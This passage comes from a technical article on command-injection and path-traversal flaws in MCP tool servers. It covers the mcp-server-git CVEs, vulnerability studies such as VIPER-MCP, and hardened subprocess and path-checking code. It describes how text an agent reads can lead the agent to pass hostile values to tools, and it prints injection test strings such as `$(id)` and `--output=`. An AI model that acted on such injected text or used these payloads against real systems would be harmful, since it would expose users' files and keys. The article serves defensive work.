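But the agent works inside the container, which includes a browser, an email program and the password manager 1Password. If Ana has logged in to them, an attacker with root access may be able to use those sessions. Bytebot also recommends connecting folders from outside the container to keep important data. The attacker can access files in those folders, and changes to them remain after Ana replaces the container.

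Isolation also depends on the options used to start the container. An early bytebot README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, used Docker's `--privileged` option, presumably because the software then ran a virtual machine inside the container. This option gives a container access to the host's devices, and a process running as root inside such a container can often take over the host.

NVD's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) records another flaw in the same tool, also exploited through a crafted path, but gives no score. The severity settings in OSV's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) give a score of 9.8 out of 10, the same as for a comparable flaw without a container. OSV's record lists a commit as the fix that its own description calls vulnerable, so the record is not evidence that a fix exists.

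### Does a local user already have a shell?

Letting a user do what she could already do is normally not a security flaw. Ana can already run Git in any folder and read her own keys, so a call with an unexpected `repo_path` gives her no new access. If only she can cause such a call, a missing check is an ordinary bug.

However, the attacker in these cases has no shell or account on Ana's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* explains that the attacker needs no credentials, only influence over what the assistant reads. The `--repository` option supports this view. Ana can open every repository with or without it, so it is useful only if some calls might not reflect what she wants.

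I find the second argument more convincing, though a flaw in the Git server adds little if the agent can already run any terminal command without asking.

Anthropic's handling of Cyata's reports changed as the demonstrated harm grew:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Cyata reports the unchecked `repo_path` and `git_init` |
| 25 June | Anthropic marks the report as informative |
| 6 July | Cyata reports the `git_diff` flaw and the route to running code |
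| 24 July | Anthropic reopens the report |
| 10 September | Anthropic accepts it |
| 17 December | Anthropic commits a fix, and the three flaws receive CVEs |

Cyata doesn't give Anthropic's reason for the first decision, but the two flaws in the June report later became CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68145. The same checks were still missing, but there was new evidence of what an attacker could do without them. The version without `git_init` is numbered 2025.9.25, which suggests that it came out almost three months before the public advisory. During that time, users of older versions had no public warning to update.

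The severity scores show a similar disagreement:

| | GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | NVD, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, `git_init` anywhere | 6.5 (medium) | 8.8 (high) |
| CVE-2025-68145, ignored repository limit | 6.4 (medium) | 9.1 (critical) |
| Where the harm falls | On other systems only | On the vulnerable system |

GitHub's assessment makes sense if the vulnerable system is only the server program, which keeps working even when Ana's files are lost. NVD's makes sense if the vulnerable system is the computer running the server. CVSS 4.0 gives less weight to harm to other systems, so choosing the narrower definition can by itself lower a score considerably, even though Ana loses the same files.

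NVD also assumes that a user has to take part in the `git_init` attack but not in the other one. This distinction is hard to justify, because both attacks begin when someone's agent reads a stranger's text. If NVD assumed that both needed a user, the other flaw's score would drop from 9.1 to 8.1, and NVD would rate `git_init` as the more serious flaw, as GitHub does. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported scores of 7.1 and 6.3 for the ignored repository limit. Other databases give those scores to the `git_diff` flaw, so The Hacker News may have confused the two.

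Estimates of how likely an attack is have varied even more. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) calls the `git_init` flaw low risk, partly because a statistical forecast put the probability of exploitation at 0.03% in April 2026. GCVE later showed 8.1% from the same forecasting system, about a year after Anthropic had removed the `git_init` tool. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed both flaws in December 2025 and recorded no known exploitation of either.

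## How common are these flaws, and how are they found?

Studies estimate the share of MCP servers that look dangerous at 17%, 9%, between 1% and 4%, or 0.3%. These figures mostly don't contradict each other, because the researchers counted different things in different sets of servers. None of them is the share of installed local servers with an exploitable flaw, which someone like Ana would want to know.

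### What a study can count

The broadest count covers every server whose code calls a dangerous function, such as one that starts a program. A narrower count includes only servers where a tool argument can reach such a call without an adequate check. The narrowest covers flaws that someone has confirmed by running the server and watching a harmful value take effect. Three handlers that Ana might write show the difference:

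| What the handler does | Calls `subprocess.run` | A tool argument reaches the call unchecked | `install"; id #` runs `id` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts `date` with no arguments | Yes | No | No |
| Starts `grep` with an argument list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pastes the value into a shell command | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The broadest count includes all three, but only the last allows command injection. A live test can also miss flaws. A tester who tried only shell characters would call the `grep` handler safe, even though it is still open to argument injection.

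### Scans of source code

Guo and colleagues made the broadest count. They collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces between July and September 2025 and discarded more than half as placeholders, inactive forks or projects without executable code. They searched the remaining 8,060 servers for calls to a list of sensitive functions. About 1,410, or 17%, contained a call that runs operating-system commands.

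The list includes Python's `subprocess.run` and Node.js's `spawn`, which many programs use safely. The search didn't establish whether a tool argument could reach the matched call, and Guo and colleagues caution that a match does not imply exploitation. Counting all types of sensitive call, they flagged 4,095 servers, about half of the total. More than 2,700 servers made network requests, which is normal for a program that connects an agent to an online service. The paper's introduction gives the share of servers with sensitive calls as only 11.2%, which doesn't match the detailed results.

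Hasan and colleagues, whose study Padilla cites, also analysed source code. They reported "general vulnerabilities" in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. That category covers ordinary software flaws rather than attacks specific to MCP, such as malicious tool descriptions, so the figure is not a rate for command injection or path traversal.

Li and Gao came closer to counting servers where an argument can reach a dangerous call. In mid-2025 they collected 67,057 servers from six registries, but scanned code from only four. They ran Semgrep, which searches source code for patterns typical of known flaws, with its default rules. They then used their own tool, MCPInspect, to check whether the suspicious lines were in code belonging to MCP tools. MCPInspect identified 833 vulnerable servers, with flaws that included code injection and SQL injection.

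To check these results, Li and Gao randomly picked 41 of the 377 servers flagged as vulnerable in one registry and read their code. In 37 of them, a tool argument went into a dangerous call without validation. If the results from the other registries are equally reliable, about 750 of the 833 flagged servers are vulnerable.

Li and Gao's rates for the registries they scanned range from 1.2% for MCP Store to 4.4% for mcp.so. Dividing 833 by 67,057 doesn't give a meaningful overall rate, because the 67,057 includes two registries whose code they didn't scan and many servers from which MCPInspect couldn't extract any tools. The 833 is a sum over four registries and may count some servers twice, since Guo and colleagues found about a third of MCP projects on more than one marketplace.

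Those rates could still be too low. MCPInspect can't extract tools that a server registers in a loop, and the manual check covered only servers that the scan had flagged, so it could measure how many alarms were false but not how many flaws the scan missed.

### Tests of running servers

In March 2025, the security company Equixly reported that 43% of the MCP servers it had tested contained command injection flaws. MCP was then four months old, and the figure covers only servers that Equixly had chosen, so it can't serve as an estimate for the tens of thousands of servers that exist now.

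In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet with his own program, Corvus. They were among 640 working servers he confirmed after searching eleven sources, including package registries and certificate records. Corvus looks for injection by sending each tool values that contain semicolons, vertical bars, backquotes or `$()` and examining the reply.

Corvus reported that 38 servers (9%) had command or SQL injection, which it counts together. It also reported that manipulated resource addresses had an effect in 24 servers. This category includes path traversal. These counts are uncertain because Corvus accepts a reply containing the test value as one sign of injection, and a harmless server might repeat that value in an error message.

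Before reporting a flaw of high or critical severity, Padilla built a separate proof and ran it against the live server. He ended up with 68 reportable vulnerabilities across all categories. When he wrote, he had published 19 of them, and the rest were still under embargo to give maintainers time to fix them.

The 9% figure is a poor guide to local servers. Padilla excluded servers that use stdio, and his attacker sends requests directly, without having to get a model to pass on a value. The population he tested also changed quickly. Three days after he confirmed servers on 21 July, 41.6% of them were gone.

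Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered shell access without access controls. Anyone who can reach such a tool can run commands with it, but the flaw is the missing access control, not injection. Sun and colleagues would exclude any of these tools meant to run commands, so the two studies could classify the same server differently.

### How VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw

VIPER-MCP, the system that Sun and colleagues built, analyses a server's code and then has an agent try to exploit what it finds. It works in these steps:

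1. CodeQL, a program for searching and analysing source code, follows each tool argument through the server. It raises an alert if the argument can reach a sink without a check that CodeQL recognises.
2. Further queries find the function around each alert, and from it the tool that an agent would have to call.
3. VIPER-MCP starts the server with extra code attached to the sinks, which records each call and its arguments.
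4. A language model writes prompts meant to make an agent call the tool with a test value, and an agent connected to the server tries them.
5. A model scores each attempt by whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the value got. VIPER-MCP then revises the most successful prompts and tries again.
6. A model examines the recorded evidence and decides whether the value had a real effect.

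The first step uses a list of 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. The list includes `execFile` and `subprocess.run`, which start no shell by default, so an alert doesn't prove that command injection is possible. A live test can settle this, but the code analysis has to guide it. The complete system triggered a flaw in 120 of 130 servers with known flaws. The count was 85 when Sun and colleagues removed the queries that connect alerts to tools, and 77 when the system chose at random which prompts to revise.

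Confirming flaws is also slow. In a sample of 500 servers, the code analysis took an average of 83 seconds per server, while the live phase took more than 13 minutes. This helps explain why the largest studies rely on code analysis alone.

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source GitHub repositories written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVEs by publication. They counted a flaw only if the injected value reached the sink and produced an observable effect. Their list of flaws with CVEs has 34 entries for command injection and 23 for path traversal. The others involve server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a value makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose.

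The 106 flaws amount to 0.27% of the repositories, but this is a minimum, not an estimate of how common such flaws are. VIPER-MCP looks for only three types of flaw, and it has to start each server in an isolated environment, which fails if the server depends on an outside service that isn't available there. The total also excludes flaws that others had already reported.

The choice of models also affects the count. Sun and colleagues tried different models in the writing and judging roles. The system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4-mini, but in at most two with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model refused to write the attacks.

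The testers also gave their prompts directly to the agent. A confirmed flaw therefore shows that an agent can pass the harmful value to the handler and that the handler acts on it, which is enough reason for a developer to fix the code. The test doesn't show that the same value would have worked from a README, because the model would first have had to treat text from a stranger as a request.

### VIPER-MCP against two other scanners

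Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 260 servers. Half had known flaws, and two security experts had judged the other half to be free of them.

| Scanner | False alarms on 130 clean servers | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

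MCPSafetyScanner uses a group of agents to probe a running server without guidance from its code. Cisco's scanner judges a server mainly from its tool descriptions and other metadata. Both tended to flag tools as vulnerable just because they were powerful, and both missed flaws that were visible only in the handler. MCPSafetyScanner normally writes a free-text report, but Sun and colleagues changed its instructions so that it gave a simple verdict, which may have made it perform worse.

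The 7.7% miss rate understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, because the tool had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public CVE records. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, so all ten must be among the 63. VIPER-MCP therefore missed 16% of the servers whose flaws other people had found.

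VIPER-MCP would still do better than MCPSafetyScanner on those 63 servers. MCPSafetyScanner detected 47 vulnerable servers in total, so even if all of them were among the 63, it would have missed 16, compared with VIPER-MCP's ten.

The absence of false alarms shows the value of requiring evidence from a running server. A tool that can delete files sounds dangerous in its description, but VIPER-MCP reports it only if a test value reaches somewhere it shouldn't. Still, zero out of 130 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%, which would mean roughly 900 false alarms in a scan of 39,884 servers. The recorded effect of each of the 106 new flaws is therefore better evidence that they are real than this comparison is.

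A developer can trust the flaws VIPER-MCP reports much more than a scan that finds none. The scanner has a low rate of false alarms, but it could still miss a flaw, and it doesn't look for argument injection as a separate type.

### Which flaws have people reported?

Shi and colleagues, at Tongji University in Shanghai, studied vulnerabilities that were already public. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and got 116 entries, of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. They found 18 more in the issue trackers of 100 popular server projects. The resulting 53 flaws affected 45 servers:

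| Type | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Path traversal | 9 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a local server through the browser) | 4 |
| SSRF | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |

Of the 53 flaws, 43 are taint-style. An attacker could trigger 40 of the 53 when an agent called a tool, and the other 13 during registration, when the client loads the server's list of tools. So in most cases the danger came from the arguments the model supplied.

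Command injection makes up about half of this list and half of VIPER-MCP's. Both lists depend on what researchers search for, which makes their agreement less informative. Calls to `exec` are easy to find, and a file created by an injected command is convincing proof. Neither list has a category for argument injection, so they don't show how common flaws like the one in `git_diff` are.

### How well do repairs work?

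Maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, on average 37.3 days after the first public report. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when Shi and colleagues stopped collecting data, and that average would have kept growing.

These times don't include any wait before a flaw became public. Anthropic fixed mcp-server-git almost six months after Cyata's first report, but by this measure the fix would count as nearly immediate. That wait also matters to users, because the flawed version remains available throughout.

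Most maintainers took the reports seriously. Shi and colleagues rated 33 responses as high-priority repairs and 8 as low-priority. In 9 cases the maintainers replied but didn't fix the flaw, and in 3 they didn't respond.

The average repair changed about 204 lines in three files, whereas Ana can fix `search_text` by changing one line. A few large commits can raise an average considerably, and a commit may also include changes unrelated to the flaw.

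In 19 cases, the maintainers replaced the unsafe implementation with a safer one. In 17, they added checks or cleaned the input, and in three they removed the feature. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

The fix for a flaw in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages and documents to Markdown, was incomplete. The server's web page tool accepted any address, including addresses on the server's own machine. After someone reported this server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw as CVE-2025-5276, a contributor added code that allowed only `http` and `https` addresses and rejected private network addresses. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and had inherited known bypasses from another project.

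A good repair also has to reach users, and many servers no longer get any repairs. Among the 8,060 servers that Guo and colleagues studied, 40.9% had changed in the past 90 days, but 21.9% hadn't changed for more than a year. Some of those may be finished, but if someone finds a flaw in one, there may be nobody left to fix it.

### Have attackers used these flaws?

These studies show that vulnerable code exists and that researchers can exploit it. None of them looked for victims, so they don't show how often anyone has attacked a real user this way.

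The US agency CISA maintains a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is one place to look for evidence that attackers have used these flaws. CISA separately found no known exploitation of two mcp-server-git flaws, but that finding dates from the month they became public, so it provides little evidence about later exploitation or about other servers.

Even a longer record without known attacks would be weak evidence that local servers are not being attacked. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after someone has noticed an attack and traced it to that flaw. A stdio server receives no network requests that a firewall could log, and Ana might see only an unsuccessful search of her notes. If she later learned that an attacker had her cloud keys, she would have little reason to connect the theft with that search.

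## How should a tool server start other programs?

Ana could fix `search_text` without starting a program. Python can open each note and test whether a line contains the pattern, so no shell or option parser would read the value. Warrick, in *Spawning subprocesses smartly and securely*, advises developers to look for such a replacement first. A language's string functions can replace `grep`, and its network functions can replace `curl`.

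This isn't always practical. No library may cover everything that Git, npm or a compiler does, and some libraries start the program themselves, as GitPython does. A library that reads a complicated format, such as an image or an archive, also handles a stranger's file inside the server's own process. A developer can work down this list:

1. Use a library or the language's own functions, and start no program.
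2. Start a fixed program with a list of arguments and no shell.
3. Run a constant shell script and pass the values to it as parameters.

A program started with an argument list may still treat a value in that list as an option. If the server uses a shell script instead, the shell also processes the value, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

The model shouldn't choose the program. If a tool has to offer several programs, its handler can check the complete value it receives against a short list of allowed names, as Sourcery's *Python Dangerous Subprocess Usage Audit* does with `ls`, `pwd` and `date`. Checking only the first word, as Node.js Security suggested, isn't enough.

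### The call in four languages

Each call below starts `grep` directly. `GREP` holds the program's full path, and `-e` and `--` keep the two values from acting as options.

| Language | Call without a shell | What brings the shell back |
|---|---|---|
| Node.js | `execFile(GREP, ["-rn", "-e", pattern, "--", folder], done)` | `shell: true` |
| Python | `subprocess.run([GREP, "-rn", "-e", pattern, "--", folder])` | `shell=True` |
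| Go | `exec.Command(GREP, "-rn", "-e", pattern, "--", folder).Output()` | `exec.Command("sh", "-c", line)` |
| Rust | `Command::new(GREP).args(["-rn", "-e", pattern, "--", folder]).output()` | `Command::new("sh").args(["-c", line])` |

Go and Rust's *process.rs* both describe their functions as passing arguments without a shell, and neither function has a setting that adds one. To use a shell, a programmer has to name it as the program to run, which is easy to spot in a review. In Node.js and Python, a programmer can also add a shell with one short option. On Windows, starting a batch file in Python, Go or Rust runs cmd.exe even if the programmer didn't ask for a shell, while `execFile` in Node.js can't start a batch file without the `shell` option.

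Python's *subprocess* explains that when a program passes a list with `shell=True` on Linux or macOS, the first element becomes the shell's script and the others become arguments to the shell itself. `subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", pattern, folder], shell=True)` therefore runs `grep` with no arguments, and the search fails. Removing `shell=True` fixes this safely. Joining the list into one string also makes the search work, but opens it to command injection.

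### When a task needs a shell

Some tasks are much shorter in a shell, such as sending one program's output through another. A program can connect the two processes itself, but the example of this in the documentation of Node.js carries the label "A very elaborate way". A constant script is a reasonable compromise:

```python
SCRIPT = 'grep -rnF -e "$1" -- "$2" | sort'
subprocess.run(["/bin/sh", "-c", SCRIPT, "search", pattern, folder])
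```

The shell assigns `search` to `$0`, its own name, and the next two elements to `$1` and `$2`. It parses commands before it expands `$1`, so it passes the pattern `$(id)` to `grep` unchanged.

The script needs the double quotes because without them the shell splits the values at spaces and expands `*`. The script also mustn't pass a parameter to `eval` or to another `sh -c`, since both would parse it as code. The method doesn't work in cmd.exe, which replaces a batch file's `%1` before it parses the commands.

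### Keeping a value from becoming an option

*Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js*, a guide in the documentation for an ESLint security plugin, warns that passing unchecked input to `find` through `execFile` can still let an attacker take over the whole system. It advises developers to accept values from users but not options. A handler can enforce this rule in four ways.

The separator `--` tells many programs that no more options follow. In `grep -rn -- --version /home/ana/notes`, `grep` searches for the text `--version`. The separator has to come before the value. Node.js Security gives this example for the Codehooks server:

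```js
const command = `coho ${sanitizedInput} -- --admintoken ${config.adminToken}`;
```

Here `--` comes after the input, so it doesn't restrict the input. If `coho` follows the usual convention, `--` also stops it from recognising `--admintoken`, the option the developer wanted.

Not every program obeys `--`. GNU `find` accepts it but still treats a later element such as `-delete` as part of its search expression. An absolute path solves this for a file or folder on Linux and macOS.

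Binding search text to an option prevents the program from reading the text as another option. In `grep -e --version`, the option `-e` takes the next element as its pattern, whatever that element contains. The joined form, `--regexp=--version`, is stronger. In Mercurial, `--rev=VALUE` would have blocked the injected `--config`, because no element would have started with `--config`.

A tool in the server create-mcp-server-stdio shows why a developer has to choose the remedy for each command. The tool finds out which program uses a network port, and it pasted the port number into a string for `exec`. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) recommends `execFile`, with `--` before values that aren't options. The first command becomes this:

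```js
execFile("/usr/bin/lsof", ["-t", "-i", `tcp:${port}`], done);
```

`--` doesn't belong before the address, because the address is the value of `-i`. It also isn't needed, since an argument that begins with `tcp:` can't be an option.

The original handler then pasted the output of `lsof` into a second command, `ps -p ${pid} -o comm=`. `lsof` prints one process number per line, so if two processes use the port, the shell reads the second number as the start of a new command. Output from another program therefore needs the same treatment as a value from the model.

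Rejecting a leading hyphen works for values that shouldn't begin with one, such as branch names, but not for `search_text`, because Ana may want to find a temperature of -5. The developer also has to know the program's other conventions. For example, the compiler `gcc` reads further options from a file if an argument consists of `@` followed by the file's name.

The remaining way is to check that the value names something that exists. This works well for Git, where `--` has a second meaning.

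### Why Git needs `--end-of-options`

Many Git commands accept both revisions, such as branches and commits, and file paths. They use `--` to separate the two. If a handler puts `--` before the value in `git diff`, it blocks the injected option but breaks the tool:

| Command | If the value is `main` | If the value is `--output=/tmp/TEST` |
|---|---|---|
| `git diff VALUE` | Compares with the branch | Writes to `/tmp/TEST` |
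| `git diff -- VALUE` | Looks for changes in a file called `main` | Looks for changes in a file of that name |
| `git diff --end-of-options VALUE --` | Compares with the branch | Reports an unknown revision |

Git's manual page *gitcli(7)* recommends `--end-of-options` to separate options from revisions in these commands. The `--` at the end marks everything before it as a revision. Without the `--`, Git infers whether `main` is a branch or a file, and stops with an error if the repository contains both.

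King (2019), who added this advice to the manual, expected the marker to work "effectively everywhere". But `git rev-parse` didn't support it until version 2.30, more than a year later, so a server that supports old versions of Git needs to test the marker on those versions.

`git_diff` can combine the marker with a check that the commit exists. In this version, `run_git` starts Git in the repository with an argument list and raises an error if Git fails:

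```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    commit = run_git(repo, "rev-parse", "--verify",
                     "--end-of-options", target + "^{commit}").strip()
    return run_git(repo, "diff", "--no-ext-diff", "--no-textconv",
                   f"--unified={int(context_lines)}", commit, "--")
```

According to Git's manual, `--verify` requires exactly one value that Git can turn into an object's identifier, and `^{commit}` requires that object to be a commit or to lead to one. `git diff` then receives only the identifier, a string of digits and the letters a to f. Anthropic's repair checks `target` in a similar way but passes the original text to `git diff`, so it relies on Git interpreting that text the same way twice. The stricter version rejects ranges such as `main..draft`. If users need ranges, the tool can take two commits as separate arguments.

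The `git_checkout` handler has to pass the branch's name instead of the commit's identifier, because checking out a commit by its identifier leaves the repository on no branch. The handler can refuse any name that starts with a hyphen or for which `refs/heads/<name>` doesn't exist.

The December 2025 repair covered only `git_diff` and `git_checkout`. olaservo's *fix(git): prevent path traversal in git_add* proposed similar hardening for other tools in the server. Developers easily miss a tool when each handler has its own check. If all handlers start Git through one function, with revisions and paths as separate parameters, that function can put the markers in the right places every time.

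### How the system finds the program

If a handler asks for `grep`, the operating system usually searches the folders listed in `PATH` and runs the first match. An attacker who can put a program called `grep` in one of those folders doesn't need to inject anything. When npm runs a project's script, for example, it adds the project's `node_modules/.bin` folder to the front of `PATH`. A tool server started by such a script could run an attacker's `grep` instead of the system's.

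Go 1.19 and later will not run a program found through the current directory unless the code specifies it explicitly, as in `./prog`. The safest choice in any language is an absolute path. If that path differs between machines, as Git's does, the server can look it up once at startup, using a `PATH` the developer trusts, and check that the result is absolute.

Changing the working directory can change which program starts if the program is given as a relative path. On Linux and macOS, Python resolves that path from the new directory. In Rust, the behaviour varies by platform and may change in later versions. An absolute path avoids the problem in both languages.

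### What the program inherits

The defaults for other settings also differ, and some are unsuitable for a tool server:

| | Python `run` | Node.js `execFile` | Go `Output` | Rust `output` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard input | The server's | An open pipe | Empty | Empty |
| Environment | The server's | The server's | The server's | The server's |
| How to replace the environment | `env={...}` | `env: {...}` | `cmd.Env = []string{...}` | `env_clear()`, then `envs(...)` |
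| Time limit | `timeout`, off by default | `timeout`, off by default | `CommandContext` | No setting |
| Output limit | No setting | `maxBuffer`, 1 MiB by default | No setting | No setting |

In a stdio server, standard input carries the client's messages. If a Python handler lets another program inherit it, that program can consume a message meant for the server. The handler should pass `stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL`, which gives the program an empty input. It should also capture the program's standard output, because output sent to the server's standard output would mix with its replies. In Node.js, a program that waits for input can hang until the handler closes its input pipe.

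The environment often contains access keys that the program doesn't need. It can also change what the program does. Rust's documentation gives the example of `GIT_DIR`, which can make `git commit` work on a different repository from the one in the working directory. A handler that checks the folder first could therefore still change the wrong repository. Some versions of `grep`, including the one on macOS, also read extra options from the `GREP_OPTIONS` variable.

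Passing a program only the environment variables it needs prevents surprises from inherited ones and keeps keys out of its error reports. A hostile program can still read the user's files. In Rust, the `env` method only adds a variable to the inherited environment, so the handler has to call `env_clear` first.

The model shouldn't choose environment variables either. If a tool needs a language setting, for example, it can offer two or three languages and set the variable itself.

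### Configuration files in a stranger's folder

Even if every argument is safe, a program can run commands from files in the folder where it works. `git status` reads `.git/config`, whose `core.fsmonitor` setting can name a program for Git to run. A normal clone doesn't copy the other repository's config file, but a downloaded archive can contain one. Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user, but Ana owns the files she unpacks, so this check doesn't protect her. ESLint's configuration file is usually JavaScript, so checking a project with ESLint usually runs code from that project.

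The handler can set the working directory to a neutral folder if the program doesn't need the project's settings. `grep` doesn't, but Git has to read the repository. For Git, the handler can override known settings, as in `git -c core.fsmonitor=false status`. The options `--no-ext-diff` and `--no-textconv` in `git_diff` stop Git from running two kinds of configured program. These measures are a denylist, so they miss other Git settings that run commands, including filters. For a folder of unknown origin, running the program in a container without access keys or private files is more reliable.

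### Limits on time and output

A search can also fail by running too long or returning too much. An empty pattern matches every line, so `grep` would return all of Ana's notes. Python's `run` keeps captured output in memory, and its `timeout` doesn't limit how much output the program can produce before the time is up.

A time limit may not stop a program. In Node.js, the time limit sends the signal `SIGTERM` by default, which a program can ignore, so the handler may need `killSignal: "SIGKILL"`. If a handler uses a shell, the time limit normally stops the shell, but the program that the shell started can keep running. In Go, unless the developer sets `WaitDelay`, a program left running this way can also keep the call waiting because it still holds the output open.

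### The repaired `search_text`

Ana decides to keep `grep`. The function `inside_notes` stands for the folder check, which returns a resolved absolute path or raises an error:

```python
import subprocess, threading

GREP = "/usr/bin/grep"
ENV = {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LC_ALL": "C.UTF-8"}
SECONDS = 10
LIMIT = 100_000

def search_text(pattern, folder):
    folder = inside_notes(folder)
    args = [GREP, "-rnF", "-e", pattern, "--", folder]
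    proc = subprocess.Popen(args, cwd="/", env=ENV,
                            stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
                            stdout=subprocess.PIPE,
                            stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL)
    timer = threading.Timer(SECONDS, proc.kill)
    timer.start()
    try:
        output = proc.stdout.read(LIMIT + 1)
        if len(output) > LIMIT:
            proc.kill()
        status = proc.wait()
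    finally:
        timer.cancel()
        proc.stdout.close()

    text = output[:LIMIT].decode("utf-8", "replace")
    if len(output) > LIMIT:
        return text + "\n[Too many results. Use a longer search term.]"
    if status < 0:
        raise TimeoutError("the search took too long")
    if status > 1 and not text:
        raise RuntimeError("the search failed")
    return text
```

The new option `-F` makes `grep` search for the exact text instead of a regular expression, so the search matches the tool's description. The `LC_ALL` setting makes `grep` read the notes as UTF-8. The handler reads at most one byte more than the limit to check whether it must cut the result short. `grep` returns status 1 if it finds nothing, which isn't an error.

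The earlier patterns now have these effects:

| Pattern | Ana's first handler | Repaired handler |
|---|---|---|
| `install"; id #` | Runs `id` | Searches for that text |
| `$(id)` | Runs `id` | Searches for that text |
| `` `id` `` | Runs `id` | Searches for that text |
| `install"`, a newline, then `id #` | Runs `id` | Searches for either line |
| `--version` | Prints the version of `grep` | Searches for that text |
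| `-5` | Searches the wrong folder for the wrong text | Searches for that text |
| `$50 deposit` | Searches for `0 deposit` | Searches for that text |

`grep` treats each line of a pattern as a separate search term, even with `-F`. That is harmless here, though Ana could refuse newlines if she wants one term per search. If the model sends `--version` as the folder, the folder check turns it into an absolute path or refuses it. The `--` before `folder` is a second safeguard in case someone later changes that check.

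### Tests and automatic checks

A useful test puts a hostile value in a note and then searches for it. If any program interprets the value instead of passing it on, the result will differ:

```python
VALUES = ['x"; id #', "$(id)", "`id`", "--version", "-5",
          "R&D", "Ana's", "*.md"]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("value", VALUES)
def test_search_is_literal(value, notes):
    (notes / "a.md").write_text(value + "\n")
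    (notes / "b.md").write_text("nothing here\n")
    expected = f"{notes}/a.md:1:{value}\n"
    assert search_text(value, str(notes)) == expected
```

`notes` is a temporary folder that the test sets as the permitted folder. Ana's first handler fails for the first five values. A handler with an argument list but no `-e` fails only for `--version` and `-5`. A test that used only shell characters would miss these two failures. The last three values are included to check that a repair hasn't broken ordinary searches.

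She also needs tests for the process itself:

- Put a program called `grep` in the server's working directory and check that the handler doesn't start it.
- Put a fake key in the server's environment and check that the started program doesn't receive it.
- Replace `grep` with a program that sleeps, and then with one that prints endlessly, and check that the handler stops both.
- Send a folder name that begins with a hyphen.
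- On Windows, check that each program the server starts is an `.exe`.

For `git_diff`, a test repository should contain a branch and a file with the same name. A test can then send `--output=` with the path of a temporary file and check that Git doesn't create it.

Static-analysis rules can catch shell use added later. The Python checker Bandit reports calls with `shell=True`, and OpenStack's *subprocess_popen_with_shell_equals_true* describes how Bandit adjusts the severity based on the command string. For JavaScript, the rule `detect-child-process` looks for function arguments that reach calls that start a process. Sourcery's *Command Injection from Function Argument Passed to child_process Invocation* gives `spawn` with `shell: true` as an example. The corresponding Python rule is `dangerous-subprocess-use-audit`.

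A rule that looks only for `shell=True` misses `["sh", "-c", line]`, so Ana needs another rule for calls that name a shell. Analysis that follows values through the code can find both. But Sun and colleagues treat shell escaping as sufficient in their command injection query, and a query built that way wouldn't flag an escaped `--version`, which still acts as an option.

Another simple rule is to let only one file in the project start programs, and to make the build fail if `subprocess`, `os.system` or a similar call appears elsewhere. Reviewers then have a single file to read closely, though they still have to check which options each handler passes to it. In godot-mcp, one shared function made many tools vulnerable, but the maintainer could fix them all in one place.

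## How should a tool server open files?

Ana's repaired `search_text` calls `inside_notes`, which has no code yet. This function has to turn the model's `folder` into a path that the handler can safely give to `grep`:

1. When the server starts, resolve the permitted folder fully, following every link.
2. Resolve the requested path in the same way.
3. Compare the two by whole names, and refuse the request if it leads outside or if anything fails.
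4. Open the resolved path instead of the original text.

```python
import os

BASE = os.path.realpath("/home/ana/notes", strict=True)

def inside_notes(requested):
    try:
        real = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, requested),
                                strict=True)
        allowed = os.path.commonpath([BASE, real]) == BASE
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        allowed = False
    if not allowed:
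        raise ValueError("no such folder in the notes")
    return real
```

`os.path.join` makes relative paths start from the notes folder. An absolute path replaces that folder, but this is harmless because the comparison comes afterwards. With `strict=True`, available since Python 3.10, `realpath` raises an error for a missing file or a loop of links instead of returning a partly resolved path.

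The `except` branch can only refuse, whereas the `catch` block in the Filesystem MCP Server could approve a path. Both kinds of refusal give the same message, because different messages could let an attacker find out which files exist elsewhere on Ana's disk.

| Value of `folder` | Result |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/notes` | Accepted |
| `2026` | Accepted as `/home/ana/notes/2026`, if it exists |
| `/home/ana/notes/../.ssh` | Refused |
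| `/home/ana/notes-private` | Refused |
| `archive`, the link to the network drive | Refused |
| `--version` | Refused, unless a folder has that name |

If Ana wants to search the archive too, she has to permit `/mnt/nas/notes-2019` as a second base folder.

In Node.js, `path.relative` gives the route from the base to the resolved path. If its first name is `..`, the path is outside:

```js
import fs from "node:fs/promises";
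import path from "node:path";

const BASE = await fs.realpath("/home/ana/notes");

async function insideNotes(requested) {
  let real;
  try {
    real = await fs.realpath(path.resolve(BASE, requested));
  } catch {
    throw new Error("no such path in the notes");
  }
  const rest = path.relative(BASE, real);
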